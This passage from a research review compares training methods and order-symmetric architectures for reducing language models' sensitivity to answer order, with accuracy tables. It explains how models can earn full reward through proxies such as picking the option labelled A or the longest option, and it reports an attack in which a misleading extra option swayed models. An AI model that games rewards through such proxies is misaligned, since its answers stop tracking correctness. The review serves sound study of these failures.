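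The extra consistency sometimes also improves accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-8B's most common answer across all 24 orders was correct 56.7% of the time with their method and 43.8% with ordinary GRPO. For Llama 3.1-8B on a general-knowledge test, training on all 24 orders instead of five raised the accuracy of the most common answer from 75% to 77%, but took nearly five times as much compute.

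*ConsistRM* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reward models, which evaluate other models' answers. Training for consistency raised the reward models' order-consistency score by 5.3 points, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 1.4.

*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) directly compares training against built-in symmetry. Decision models are language models that choose quickly from a list without writing out their reasoning. The table gives average accuracy over seven datasets and how many points it drops when an answer counts only if it is correct in every order tested.

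| Method | Average accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.9% | 10.4 |
| New random order in each of two passes through the data | 68.6% | 9.8 |
| The same with four passes | 67.7% | 9.5 |
| Average over eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 |
| Options encoded without seeing the question | 60.5% | 0 |
| Tree attention | 67.9% | 0 |

Tree attention uses shared starting positions and a mask between options, much like Set-LLM. It removed all order sensitivity without lowering average accuracy. Shuffling hardly helped, perhaps because the repeated passes led to overfitting. Correcting for a general preference for certain positions didn't help either, which suggests that the effect of position varies by question.

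Shuffling had a larger effect in *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026), which fine-tuned a decision model called Laya on the same examples in three ways and measured how often reordering changed its answer. The answer changed on 11.4% of questions without shuffling, 7.2% with shuffling, and 0.5% with an order-symmetric layout. Accuracy was about 86% in all three cases. So training can reduce order sensitivity considerably, but symmetry reduced it more in both studies.

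### Letters bring the cue back

In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, the first option was always labeled A, so the models could have learned to choose either the first position or the letter. Teng and colleagues changed each cue separately in models without extra training and found that both affected answers. Changing only the letters changed 9.1% of answers for Gemma 4 12B and 14.0% for Qwen3-8B. Changing only the positions changed 12.0% for Gemma and 22.7% for Qwen.

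An order-symmetric model can still choose by letter if the letter is part of the option's text. Suppose the options are "A: 7" and "B: 9", and swapping the answers gives "A: 9" and "B: 7". These are two different sets of options, so order symmetry doesn't require the model to treat them alike. If the correct option is always A in training, the model can learn "choose the option marked A" and earn full reward. Egressy and Stühmer removed the numbering from one of their datasets because it implies an order.

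Moving each label with its option doesn't solve the problem. *LightDecision-1* (2026) describes another order-symmetric decision model, in which each option keeps its name when the options are reordered. The model gives each option the same probability in every order, but it can still learn "choose A" if the correct option is always named A in training. To rule this out, the designer has to remove the labels or build in a second symmetry that swaps labels between options without moving their text, which is like recolouring each object in a maze separately. Without labels, the model can answer by writing out the text of its choice, as Set-LLM does.

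### The longest or most confident option

Reordering the options doesn't change how long each one is or how confident it sounds. If the correct option is always the longest in training, a model that chooses the longest option earns full reward and makes the same choice in every order. The symmetry therefore doesn't rule out "choose the longest option" or, for the same reason, "choose the most confidently worded option". Rewarding consistency across orders doesn't rule them out either, since both rules are already consistent.

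Teng and colleagues showed that order symmetry doesn't protect a model from misleading content. They gave each question an extra option, which stated that one of the wrong options was correct. The rebuilt Set-LLM switched to the named option on 23% of questions with Gemma 4 12B and 15% with Qwen3-8B. This was an attack on finished models, not a case of a model learning a proxy from rewards.

Prism-1 never switched, because it scores each option without seeing the others. If s(o) is the score of option o, its probability is

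P(o) = exp s(o) / Σ exp s(o′), summed over all the options o′.

Scoring each option separately rules out some further proxies, such as "choose the middle number". For the same question, that rule requires s(2) > s(3) when the options are 1, 2 and 3, but s(3) > s(2) when they are 2, 3 and 4, and both can't be true. "Choose the longest" remains possible, since the score can be the option's length. Separate scoring also makes it hard to answer questions where the correct option depends on the others, such as "none of the above" or "the odd one out".

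A short search found no order-symmetric model trained on rewards that it could have earned equally well by pursuing a proxy. Egressy and Stühmer trained theirs on correct answers rather than rewards. Khan and L used a partly reward-based method, but the correct option was equally common in every position, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

Repeating the always-A experiment with unlabelled options and a symmetric model would mainly check the derivation above. A more informative experiment would make the correct option both first and longest in training. An ordinary model could then learn to pick the first option, pick the longest option or do the maths, but a symmetric model could learn only the last two. If the symmetric model picked the longest option more often in testing than the ordinary model did, removing the position cue would have strengthened reliance on length. Something similar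 may have happened with colour and rank in Hanabi.

### When order carries meaning

Order symmetry does not hold for a list whose order matters, such as the steps of a recipe or log entries without dates. The meaning of an option such as "both of the above" also depends on its position. If each log entry has a date, the model can recover the order from the text.

Suppose a customer asks an assistant to close an account and then asks it to keep the account open, and the assistant should follow the later request. A model that treats the two requests as a set must give the same response when their order is reversed, so it can be right for only one order. If both orders occur in training, this is incorrect equivariance, and the designer will see the errors. If customers in the training data always ask to close the account first, the model can learn "keep the account open" without making any errors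 in training.

Set-LLM lets the designer choose which parts of the text to treat as sets, and it keeps the word order within each option. Egressy and Stühmer also tested a version that ignored the order of all the words in the prompt. This version scored 32.1% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 57.8% for Set-LLM with the same training and 25% for guessing.
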